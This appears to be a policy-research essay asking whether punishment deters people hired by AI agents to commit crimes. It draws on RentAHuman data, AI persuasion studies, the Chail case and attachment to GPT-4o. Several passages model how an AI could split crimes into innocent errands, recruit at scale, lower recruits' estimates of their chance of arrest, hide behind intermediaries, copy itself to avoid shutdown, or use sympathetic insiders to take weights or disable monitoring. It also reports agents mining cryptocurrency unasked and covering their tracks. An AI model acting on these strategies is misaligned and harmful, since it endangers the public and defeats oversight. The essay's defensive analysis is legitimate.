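An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as sending messages or making payments, as well as answer questions. Agents can already advertise jobs to people, and researchers have measured how well AI models persuade. Nobody seems to have tested whether punishment deters people an AI tries to hire, so we have to infer the answer from these findings and from what human recruiters do.

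### A marketplace where software can hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks such as photographing a place or delivering an object. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software. The median pay was $25, and the median job had 29 applicants.

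The study's data don't show whether a poster was an autonomous agent or a person using software. One account, which sometimes called itself "Claude", posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. That suggests automation, but a person can write a program to post jobs, and Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that they cannot rule out a human operator. The workers had even less information, because the site listed 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who had used the software channels.

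The number of applicants shows that many people will respond to such an offer, but not that they would do the work. Job posters had filled fewer than 3 per cent of the 12,049 places on offer. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page and did the task, but was neither accepted nor paid.

One plainly suspicious job offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar recognise it as money-mule recruitment. Other jobs that they classed as security risks look harmless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes one in full, in which an agent asked for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona.

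Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, one of which flags posters who ask applicants to contact them on WhatsApp or Telegram. The rules flagged 52 jobs, and the researchers considered only one harmless. The error rate would probably be higher on new jobs, because they tested the rules on the 303 jobs they had already read and labelled. Their figures are also inconsistent. They count 51 correct flags but list only 35 abusive jobs by type. And a rule based on suspicious wording would miss an ordinary errand that is part of a crime.

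### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

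In another experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, and whether they felt that a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

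When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no measurable effect on a new donation. This fading may not matter to a recruiter who needs somebody's cooperation for one afternoon.

But giving away a few pence is very different from risking prison. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, whereas a stranger who receives an unexpected job offer may not reply at all. The experiments suggest that an AI could be at least as persuasive in text as a skilled human recruiter once somebody is willing to listen, but they do not show how many people it could persuade to commit a crime.

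### Recruits who see only one errand

A threat of punishment can deter a recruit only if he knows it applies to the job. An AI could hide this from him by dividing a criminal plan into errands that are each lawful. In one of Krook's examples, an agent preparing a terrorist attack hires different people to buy a backpack, rent storage space and buy tickets to a sporting event. The Chinese hackers deceived Claude in much the same way, by posing as a security company and giving it small tasks that looked harmless.

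Human criminals can also divide a plan among helpers, but somebody has to write to each helper, answer his questions and check his work. An AI could do this for fifty people at once, so dividing up a plan would probably become easier and more common.

English law calls someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime an innocent agent. Krook illustrates this with an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. If an AI had planned the poisoning, the court might have had nobody to convict, because the law does not treat software as a person who can intend a crime.

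Krook considers five scenarios, including an agent that breaks the law without being asked and one that a criminal deliberately directs. For each, he asks whether the user, the developer, the AI and the hired person would be liable. Of the 20 outcomes, one is clear liability, for the criminal user. Ten depend on such things as what the person knew, and nine involve no liability. The tally makes the gap in the law look larger than it is, because five of those nine outcomes concern the AI itself.

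In all five scenarios, the hired person's liability depends on what he knew. A court can therefore already punish someone who knowingly helps an AI commit a crime. Krook adds that deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge.

Dividing up the work has limits. Somebody still has to light the fire, and he will usually understand what he is doing unless the AI deceives him as thoroughly as the callers deceived Zhumagul Kurbanova in St Petersburg. A plan with more people in it can also fail in more places. If it needs five errands and each worker is 80 per cent reliable, the chance that all five get done is

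0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

An AI could hire two people for each errand. If they fail independently, the chance that a given errand gets done rises to 96 per cent, and the chance that the whole plan succeeds rises to 82 per cent. But the AI must then pay ten people, any of whom may notice something odd.

Recruits can use AI too. Someone too embarrassed to ask a friend about a job offer can ask a chatbot whether it looks legal. It is unclear how many people would think to do this, and a recruiter could tell them not to, as the Russian callers did.

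### Strict liability for hired people

In his introduction and conclusion, Krook proposes strict liability for people hired by an AI where the risks of such work are common knowledge. Under strict liability, a court can convict someone without proving that he knew about the crime or intended it. Krook takes a milder position in his chapter on hired people, where he writes that an accessory must at least know the essential facts of the crime. He also suggests there that courts may come to expect reasonable care from people who take orders from an AI. Someone who accepted a huge sum without asking questions would then be negligent. Krook gives no evidence that strict liability would deter hired people.

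There is a reasonable case that punishing helpers regardless of what they knew might deter recruiters. Everyone who ran errands for strangers would have a reason to be careful or to ask for more money, so recruiters would gain less by deceiving them. Courts would also no longer have to decide which claims of ignorance were true.

But the incentive would be tiny as long as most errands are innocent. Suppose one errand in 10,000 is part of a crime, one in ten of those leads to a conviction, and a conviction is as bad for the worker as losing £20,000. His expected punishment for accepting an errand is

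1/10,000 × 1/10 × £20,000 = £0.20

Nobody would turn down a £20 errand because of an expected punishment of 20p. A worker who values his time at £12 an hour would spend at most a minute checking the offer. If one errand in a hundred were criminal, the expected punishment would be £20, and he would have good reason to stop running errands altogether, including the 99 harmless ones.

The law could avoid this by punishing only people who ignored obvious warning signs. That standard is close to ordinary negligence, and it may be what Krook means by common knowledge. It could make people hesitate to receive large sums for a stranger, but it would do little to prevent errands involving a backpack or a pair of tickets, which have no warning signs.

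Strict liability could also make an AI harder to find. A worker who reads about an attack and remembers a strange errand could show the police his messages. But if running the errand made him guilty, he has a reason to delete them, much as Ashton Evans got rid of his phone after the London warehouse fire. Parliament could reduce this problem by exempting anyone who comes forward promptly.

Krook would hold users liable too. He compares someone who lets an agent loose to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is liable under Britain's Animals Act 1971 for the harm it does. Holding users liable seems more likely to deter, because the user decides whether to run the agent and whether to give it his bank card. But Krook points out that a user may have no warning if the agent has never misbehaved before.

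### Persuasion instead of pay

A recruit who does know that the job is a crime will refuse if the punishment he expects outweighs the reward. An AI could change his mind by offering more money, as any recruiter can, or by persuading him that he won't be caught.

The student with the bank account would refuse an extra £500 if he correctly put his chance of conviction at 5 per cent, which makes the expected punishment worth £1,000. If the recruiter persuades him that the chance is only 2 per cent, the expected punishment falls to £400 and he accepts. This saves the recruiter at least the further £500 the student would otherwise have wanted.

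Persuasion of this kind also makes longer sentences less of a deterrent. Doubling the sentence adds £1,000 to the punishment the student expects if he thinks the chance of conviction is 5 per cent, but only £20 if an AI has convinced him that the chance is 0.1 per cent.

It is uncertain whether an AI could do this. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about policies and donations, not about their own chances of going to prison, and people may be harder to persuade when they have a lot to lose. But the chance of arrest is a factual question that most recruits know little about, and the AI in the experiments persuaded participants by making many claims whose accuracy they could not judge. A recruiter with a long list of reassuring statistics, true or false, might persuade recruits in the same way.

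An AI might also adapt its pitch to each recruit, for instance by stressing the money to someone in debt and the harmlessness of the job to someone with scruples. The experiments do not show how much this would add, since the AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how many claims it made.

The state could use the same technique. A bank's chatbot could explain to a young customer how often mules lose their accounts and answer his doubts one by one. The small trial of the film *Crooks on Campus* gives some reason to think this could work.

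### Cheap search

Even if most people refuse, a recruiter can look for the few who don't. If each approach costs m and the share of people who accept is a, finding one recruit costs m/a on average.

Suppose a human recruiter spends ten minutes on each stranger and values that time at £2, while an AI spends a penny on computing. Suppose also that a heavier sentence halves the share of people who accept.

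| Recruiter | Cost of one approach | Cost per recruit if 1 in 1,000 accepts | Cost per recruit if 1 in 2,000 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | £2 | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| AI | 1p | £10 | £20 |

The heavier sentence adds £2,000 per recruit to the human recruiter's costs and £10 to the AI's. These figures are invented, and the real difference could be smaller because human recruiters can also send the same message to thousands of people and spend time only on those who reply.

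An AI could also save time by approaching many people at once. If it kept talking to five other willing people, it could replace an arrested money mule the same day. Recruits with rare skills, such as bomb-making, would remain scarce no matter how many messages it sent.

A wide search is also likely to find the people the law deters least, such as teenagers below the age of criminal responsibility or people who badly need money. Swedish gangs hire such teenagers, and an AI could end up doing the same without choosing them for their immunity, just by continuing to approach the kinds of people who had said yes before.

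### Money, accounts and trust

Being able to write messages easily is of little use to an AI that can't send them or pay the people who answer. Online platforms can demand proof of identity and block accounts that contact thousands of strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such checks to become stricter as AI improves, and warn that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach its intended audience.

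An agent needs a user's login or bank card to hire someone on an ordinary gig-work site, as Krook acknowledges. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* quotes a security executive as saying that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a password or access to a tool. If the user sees a payment he does not recognise, he can take back his card, or a bank can block it. A state that hires saboteurs has its own budget and can open as many accounts as it likes.

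An AI might still obtain money without permission. Krook cites a case in which an agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training began to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. Some recruits would accept payment in cryptocurrency, which 13 of the 303 jobs on RentAHuman offered. Or the AI could promise money and never pay, as Wagner did with the men who burned the London warehouse, but this would work only until recruits heard about it.

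An AI recruiter may find trust harder to obtain than money. In the British Home Office survey, most people who had moved money did so for someone they knew. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with human strangers and caution that it may not outperform people the listener already knows. An AI might do better with people who treat a chatbot as a friend, but it would start as a stranger to most people it approached.

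An AI could get around this by paying one person to recruit his friends, as Wagner used Dylan Earl. But it would depend on that organiser, who is much harder to replace than someone who runs a single errand. An organiser also knows that he is arranging crimes and has time to think about the penalty. Punishing organisers therefore seems more likely to hinder an AI than punishing the people who run its errands.

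### Recruits who report the offer

Every approach carries the risk that the person will go to the police. Write a for the chance that he accepts and r for the chance that he reports the offer. If the AI approaches people one at a time, the chance that it finds a recruit before anyone reports it is

a / (a + r)

Suppose an AI asks one person after another to help, and one in a thousand accepts while one in a thousand reports it. The chance that it finds a recruit before anyone reports it is one half. If a heavier sentence for recruits halves the number who accept without changing the number who report, that chance falls to one third. The effect is larger when the plan needs several people. The chance of finding five recruits before anyone reports it falls from 1 in 32 to 1 in 243.

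A criminal sentence that adds only £10 to the AI's search costs could therefore still make it much more likely that someone reports the AI before it has found enough people. Doubling the number of people who report would have the same effect as halving the number who accept. A government might double reporting by offering a reward and a simple way to forward suspicious messages.

The AI could reduce the risk by sending all its messages within a few minutes, so that it finished recruiting before the police read the first report. But a crime that takes days to prepare would still give the police time to act. The AI could also look for people who are unlikely to report anything, such as migrants without legal status or people with convictions. And the police may receive so many reports of ordinary scams that they overlook the one about the AI.

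### What discovery would cost an AI

A recruiter who can easily replace recruits loses little when the police stop one of them, and an AI could replace them more easily than any other recruiter. If an AI only had to find a replacement after each arrest, punishing recruits would hardly constrain it.

But an arrest could harm an AI more than it harms a hostile state. When a British court convicts a saboteur, the Russian officers behind him keep their jobs and carry on. An AI runs on somebody's computers, and whoever controls them can switch it off. AISI ended every run of its test within an hour of the first security alert. Live Science reports that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the company's own tests found that the model had problems keeping to the scope of a task.

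Neither case began with an arrest, but an arrested recruit could alert investigators in a similar way. His phone might hold the recruiter's messages, an account name and a payment record. Investigators could take these to the platform, find the customer whose card paid for the job, and learn from him or from an AI company which system sent the messages. No known investigation has traced an AI acting on its own this way, so this is an inference from how police trace human recruiters.

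The risk can be added to the earlier condition for when an attempt is worthwhile. As before, V is the value of a successful act, q is the chance that someone stops it and c is the cost of an attempt. Write d for the chance that the attempt leads investigators to the AI, whether or not it succeeds, and L for what the AI would lose by being shut down. Leaving aside any value in a failed attempt, an AI that weighed these things would go ahead only if

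(1 − q)V − dL > c

Suppose the act is worth 100 units to the AI, the authorities stop half of all attempts, and recruits cost almost nothing. If the AI would lose 5,000 units by being shut down, because it could no longer achieve anything else it hoped to, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery, d, is below 1 per cent. A state that expects to survive discovery has a much smaller loss, L, and can accept a far higher risk.

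The recruit's sentence is not part of this condition, but it can affect d if a court offers him a shorter one in return for his messages. In Krook's scenario of an anonymous user, the hired person may be the only human the police can identify, which Krook notes would give them a strong incentive to hold him responsible. He would also be their best lead, so they may gain more from his cooperation than from his punishment.

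Shutting down an AI incapacitates the recruiter instead of the recruit. This would be less effective if the AI had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, or if it ran on a model that anyone could download. The authorities would have to find every copy, and the AI would lose little if they found only one. Krook similarly argues against punishing AI systems because a user can simply open a new account.

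An AI might not value staying in operation at all. An agent built for one short task might have nothing to lose once the task was done, in which case L would be close to zero. An AI might also misjudge d, as human recruits misjudge their chances of arrest.

An AI that did have a lot to lose might try harder to hide instead of giving up. According to The Indian Express's *Why Hugging Face hack should make you worry more about AI*, OpenAI agents that had cheated on a test in 2026 looked for ways to cover their tracks. An AI that hired people could put more intermediaries between itself and the crime and tell each of them less. Each arrest would then reveal less, but the AI would have to approach more people, any of whom could report it.

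## People who would help an AI because they side with it

A recruit who sides with an AI is less likely than a stranger to report it, and he may not want to be paid. Such recruits might include users attached to a particular chatbot, people whose delusions a chatbot reinforces, people who think AI systems have moral rights, and people who would welcome AI replacing humanity. Most of these people would presumably never commit a crime for an AI. Those who might do so would differ greatly in their reasons for fearing or ignoring a sentence.

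### Attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and within five days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. A petition to keep it attracted more than 20,000 signatures, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* adds that users in China threatened to cancel their subscriptions and reportedly wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank.

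*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from nine days of the first protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described practical dependence on it, for instance in creative work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how committed users talked but not how common such attachment was. Lai also notes that people on X write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief.

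The campaign continued after the model was withdrawn. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal that a supporter published that October. He wanted OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that the model would survive even if the company stopped running it.

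Petitions, letters and cancelled subscriptions are all lawful. It is harder to tell whether any users were acting on a chatbot's behalf. Clubic quotes a woman on Reddit who passed on what her companion, "Marko", had told her the night before. One post Lai reproduces reads "We all want to live. Find a place for everyone!" It seems to be a plea in the models' own voice, but a reader can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, or whether a chatbot asked anyone to post it. Lai's collection also includes automated accounts. A researcher would need the whole conversation to show that a chatbot had directed a user.

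Even a tiny share of users can be a large number of people. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Clubic calculates as 800,000 of 800 million. Some of them must have preferred it for practical reasons, but Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* points out that free users had lost access in August, so the figure leaves out any of them who still missed it. Nobody knows what share would break the law to save the model, but an invented rate of one in 10,000 would mean 80 people. A companion chatbot would already be talking to these people, so it would not have to search for them.

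### Would prison deter an attached user?

A user might do what his chatbot asked without thinking about the law, like the people in the British survey who moved money as a favour to a friend or relative.

If he did think about it, prison would threaten the very thing he wanted to keep. Suppose a company is about to withdraw his chatbot and he could save it by helping somebody steal a copy. Write k for the value he places on keeping it, p for his chance of conviction and f for everything else he would lose by being convicted. He can enjoy the chatbot only if he stays out of prison, so he acts when

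(1 − p) × k > p × f

Suppose a helper values his chatbot at £20,000, would lose it if convicted, and considers the punishment as bad as losing another £50,000. He would go ahead at a 25 per cent chance of conviction but not at 30 per cent. Certain conviction would stop him even if he valued the chatbot at £1 million, because he would lose it, but it would not stop a believer who values a successful attack at £1 million, because he gets what he wants even if he spends twenty years in a cell.

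Punishment may be less of a deterrent to a user who wants the model to survive for its own sake. Lai mentions a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Someone who sees a shutdown as a death might accept prison to prevent it, as some people would for a human friend.

But attached users can also help a model without breaking any law. The first protest kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for another six months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. If OpenAI released the weights, as proposed in October, it could no longer withdraw the model. The protests do not show that GPT-4o sought any of this. Still, an AI that wanted to avoid being shut down might gain more from loyal customers than from criminals, and the threat of prison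 cannot deter customers from petitioning legally.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when he took a crossbow to Windsor Castle on Christmas morning in 2021. He told a police officer in the private grounds that he was there to kill the Queen. He said he wanted to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command killed hundreds of Indian civilians.

The judge found that Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*). He had applied to join the armed forces partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and did not join Replika, an app for creating AI companions, until 2 December.

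Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages, over 200 a day, with a chatbot companion he called Sarai, according to BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. When he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied "That's very wise", according to Krook. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. But it had also told him that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, yet agreed that they would be united in death. These contradictory replies look more like those of a program that tended to agree with a lonely user than those of one pursuing its own plan.

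The sentencing remarks contain no finding that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, although Krook writes that the judge, Hilliard, found this and Help Net Security similarly reported that he accepted its influence. Professor Blackwood, a psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution, thought the chatbot's support may have served to "bolster and reinforce" Chail's intentions. Another psychiatrist, Dr Brown, thought Chail's depressed and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement. Hilliard did find that by Christmas Chail was psychotic and believed he could communicate through the chatbot with an angel whom he would join after death. He also accepted that Chail had abandoned the attack because Chail remembered being told that his purpose was to live.

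The chatbot therefore seems to have encouraged the attack and then helped to end it, and Chail was never acting on its behalf. Krook's legal point doesn't depend on how much the messages influenced Chail, because in English law a few encouraging words can make someone an accessory. Krook cites an appeal case in which the court gave the example of a husband who learns that a would-be killer plans to kill his wife. If the husband replies "oh goody" to the killer, that is enough encouragement. A person who had written Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

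By December, the threat of a longer sentence could hardly have deterred Chail. He expected the guards to shoot him, and he told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. In Becker's terms, he counted his own death partly as a gain. The threat of prison was more likely to influence him early in the year, when he was working, living at home and not yet psychotic.

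Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and five more on licence. He reduced the terms because of Chail's mental disorder but held that Chail still bore significant responsibility. As with a convinced terrorist, the case for confining such a man rests on the danger he poses. Treatment may reduce that danger more than the length of his sentence does. Chail stopped experiencing Sarai after he began taking antipsychotic medication.

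An earlier warning might also have stopped Chail. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai, and he first told the chatbot he was an assassin 20 days before his arrest. If the company had passed such messages to a human reviewer, somebody might have called the police. But people also use these apps for role play, so a reviewer would have had to tell a plan from a fantasy, and the reviews would have given other users less privacy.

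Chail's case shows what can happen but not how often. Clubic reports that OpenAI faces several wrongful-death lawsuits, some over people who had discussed suicide with GPT-4o at length. Those are allegations about users who harmed themselves, not users who committed crimes for an AI.

### Belief in AI rights

Many people who are neither deluded nor attached to a chatbot think that some AI systems are sentient (able to feel) or could become so. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has surveyed US adults about this since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in a representative sample of 1,099 people in late 2024, 17 per cent believed that sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent did not, and the rest were unsure. In a second sample, from a website that recruits research participants, only 11 per cent believed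 it, although 64 per cent had talked to an AI, compared with 29 per cent of the representative sample. Talking to chatbots therefore does not convince everyone that they can feel. The institute ran another survey in 2025, but its *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results.

Support for rights is more common than belief that sentient AI already exists. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites an earlier finding from the same series that 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Yet in the 2024 survey, 66 per cent of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Someone can think that a sentient machine would deserve protection and for that reason not want anyone to build one. Someone can also support rights for an AI and still want it restrained, so not everyone who supports AI rights is a potential ally of an AI that harms people.

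Only a small minority would give AIs rights similar to those of humans. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* describes a September 2025 poll of 353 people who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 38 per cent thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 34 per cent thought no AI should have any, and 8 per cent (about 28 people) favoured human-like rights. Specialists are also divided. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 42 per cent of the practitioners surveyed strongly rejected the claim that AI models will ever need protections like human rights. Another 17 per cent rejected it less firmly and 21 per cent were neutral, so at most a fifth agreed.

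These answers do not measure how many people would break the law for an AI. People can lawfully believe in AI rights and argue for them openly. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* describes a newspaper debate in early 2026 over whether AI should have legal personhood. Some people also make a living from the subject. *Digital Minds in 2025* lists fellowships and funding for research on the welfare of AI systems, and *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* describes a later round of grants for scholars and for people changing careers. A researcher on such a fellowship could lose his job and standing after an arrest, even without going to prison. He has more to fear than most couriers do, and he has a lawful way to pursue the same goal.

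A few people might decide that lawful argument is too slow. Someone who thinks that deleting a model is like killing a person would see a prison sentence for preventing it as further proof of injustice, and his friends might honour him for serving it, as Irish republicans honoured their prisoners. *The Sentience Readiness Index* cites a warning by the researcher Lucius Caviola that public and expert opinion on AI sentience may diverge and create conditions for conflict. If that happens, courts would have good reason to punish the theft or sabotage but not the belief behind it, because prosecuting people for their views would give peaceful campaigners a grievance they do not have now.

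### People who welcome AI taking over

Some people think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in the 1980s, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI succession and not fear it. Both made their case in public as established researchers, and neither argument requires anyone to break the law.

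It is unclear how many people share this view. The support for banning sentient AI suggests that few Americans do, but people can oppose a ban without wanting AI to take over. Even someone who wanted a takeover might not help every AI that asked. They might hope for a wise successor to humanity and see no merit in a system that needed them to commit a crime.

A committed supporter could resemble the terrorists who value their cause more than their freedom. He might be even harder to deter if he expects AI to replace human governments soon, because he may not expect to serve a long sentence. But people who hold the view as a theory about the distant future may feel no need to act on it.

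The most useful sympathiser would be an employee of an AI company who could copy a model's weights or turn off the monitoring. Like the airline staff who helped traffickers at Schiphol, he would be hard to replace and would have a well-paid career to lose. The company would also know which few people had access, so he would be far more likely to be caught than a stranger who ran an errand. The threat of punishment should therefore deter him more than it deters most recruits. But if he copied the weights anyway, arresting him would not recover a copy that had already left the company. A rule that two people must approve any transfer of the weights could stop him beforehand, even if he did not fear prison.
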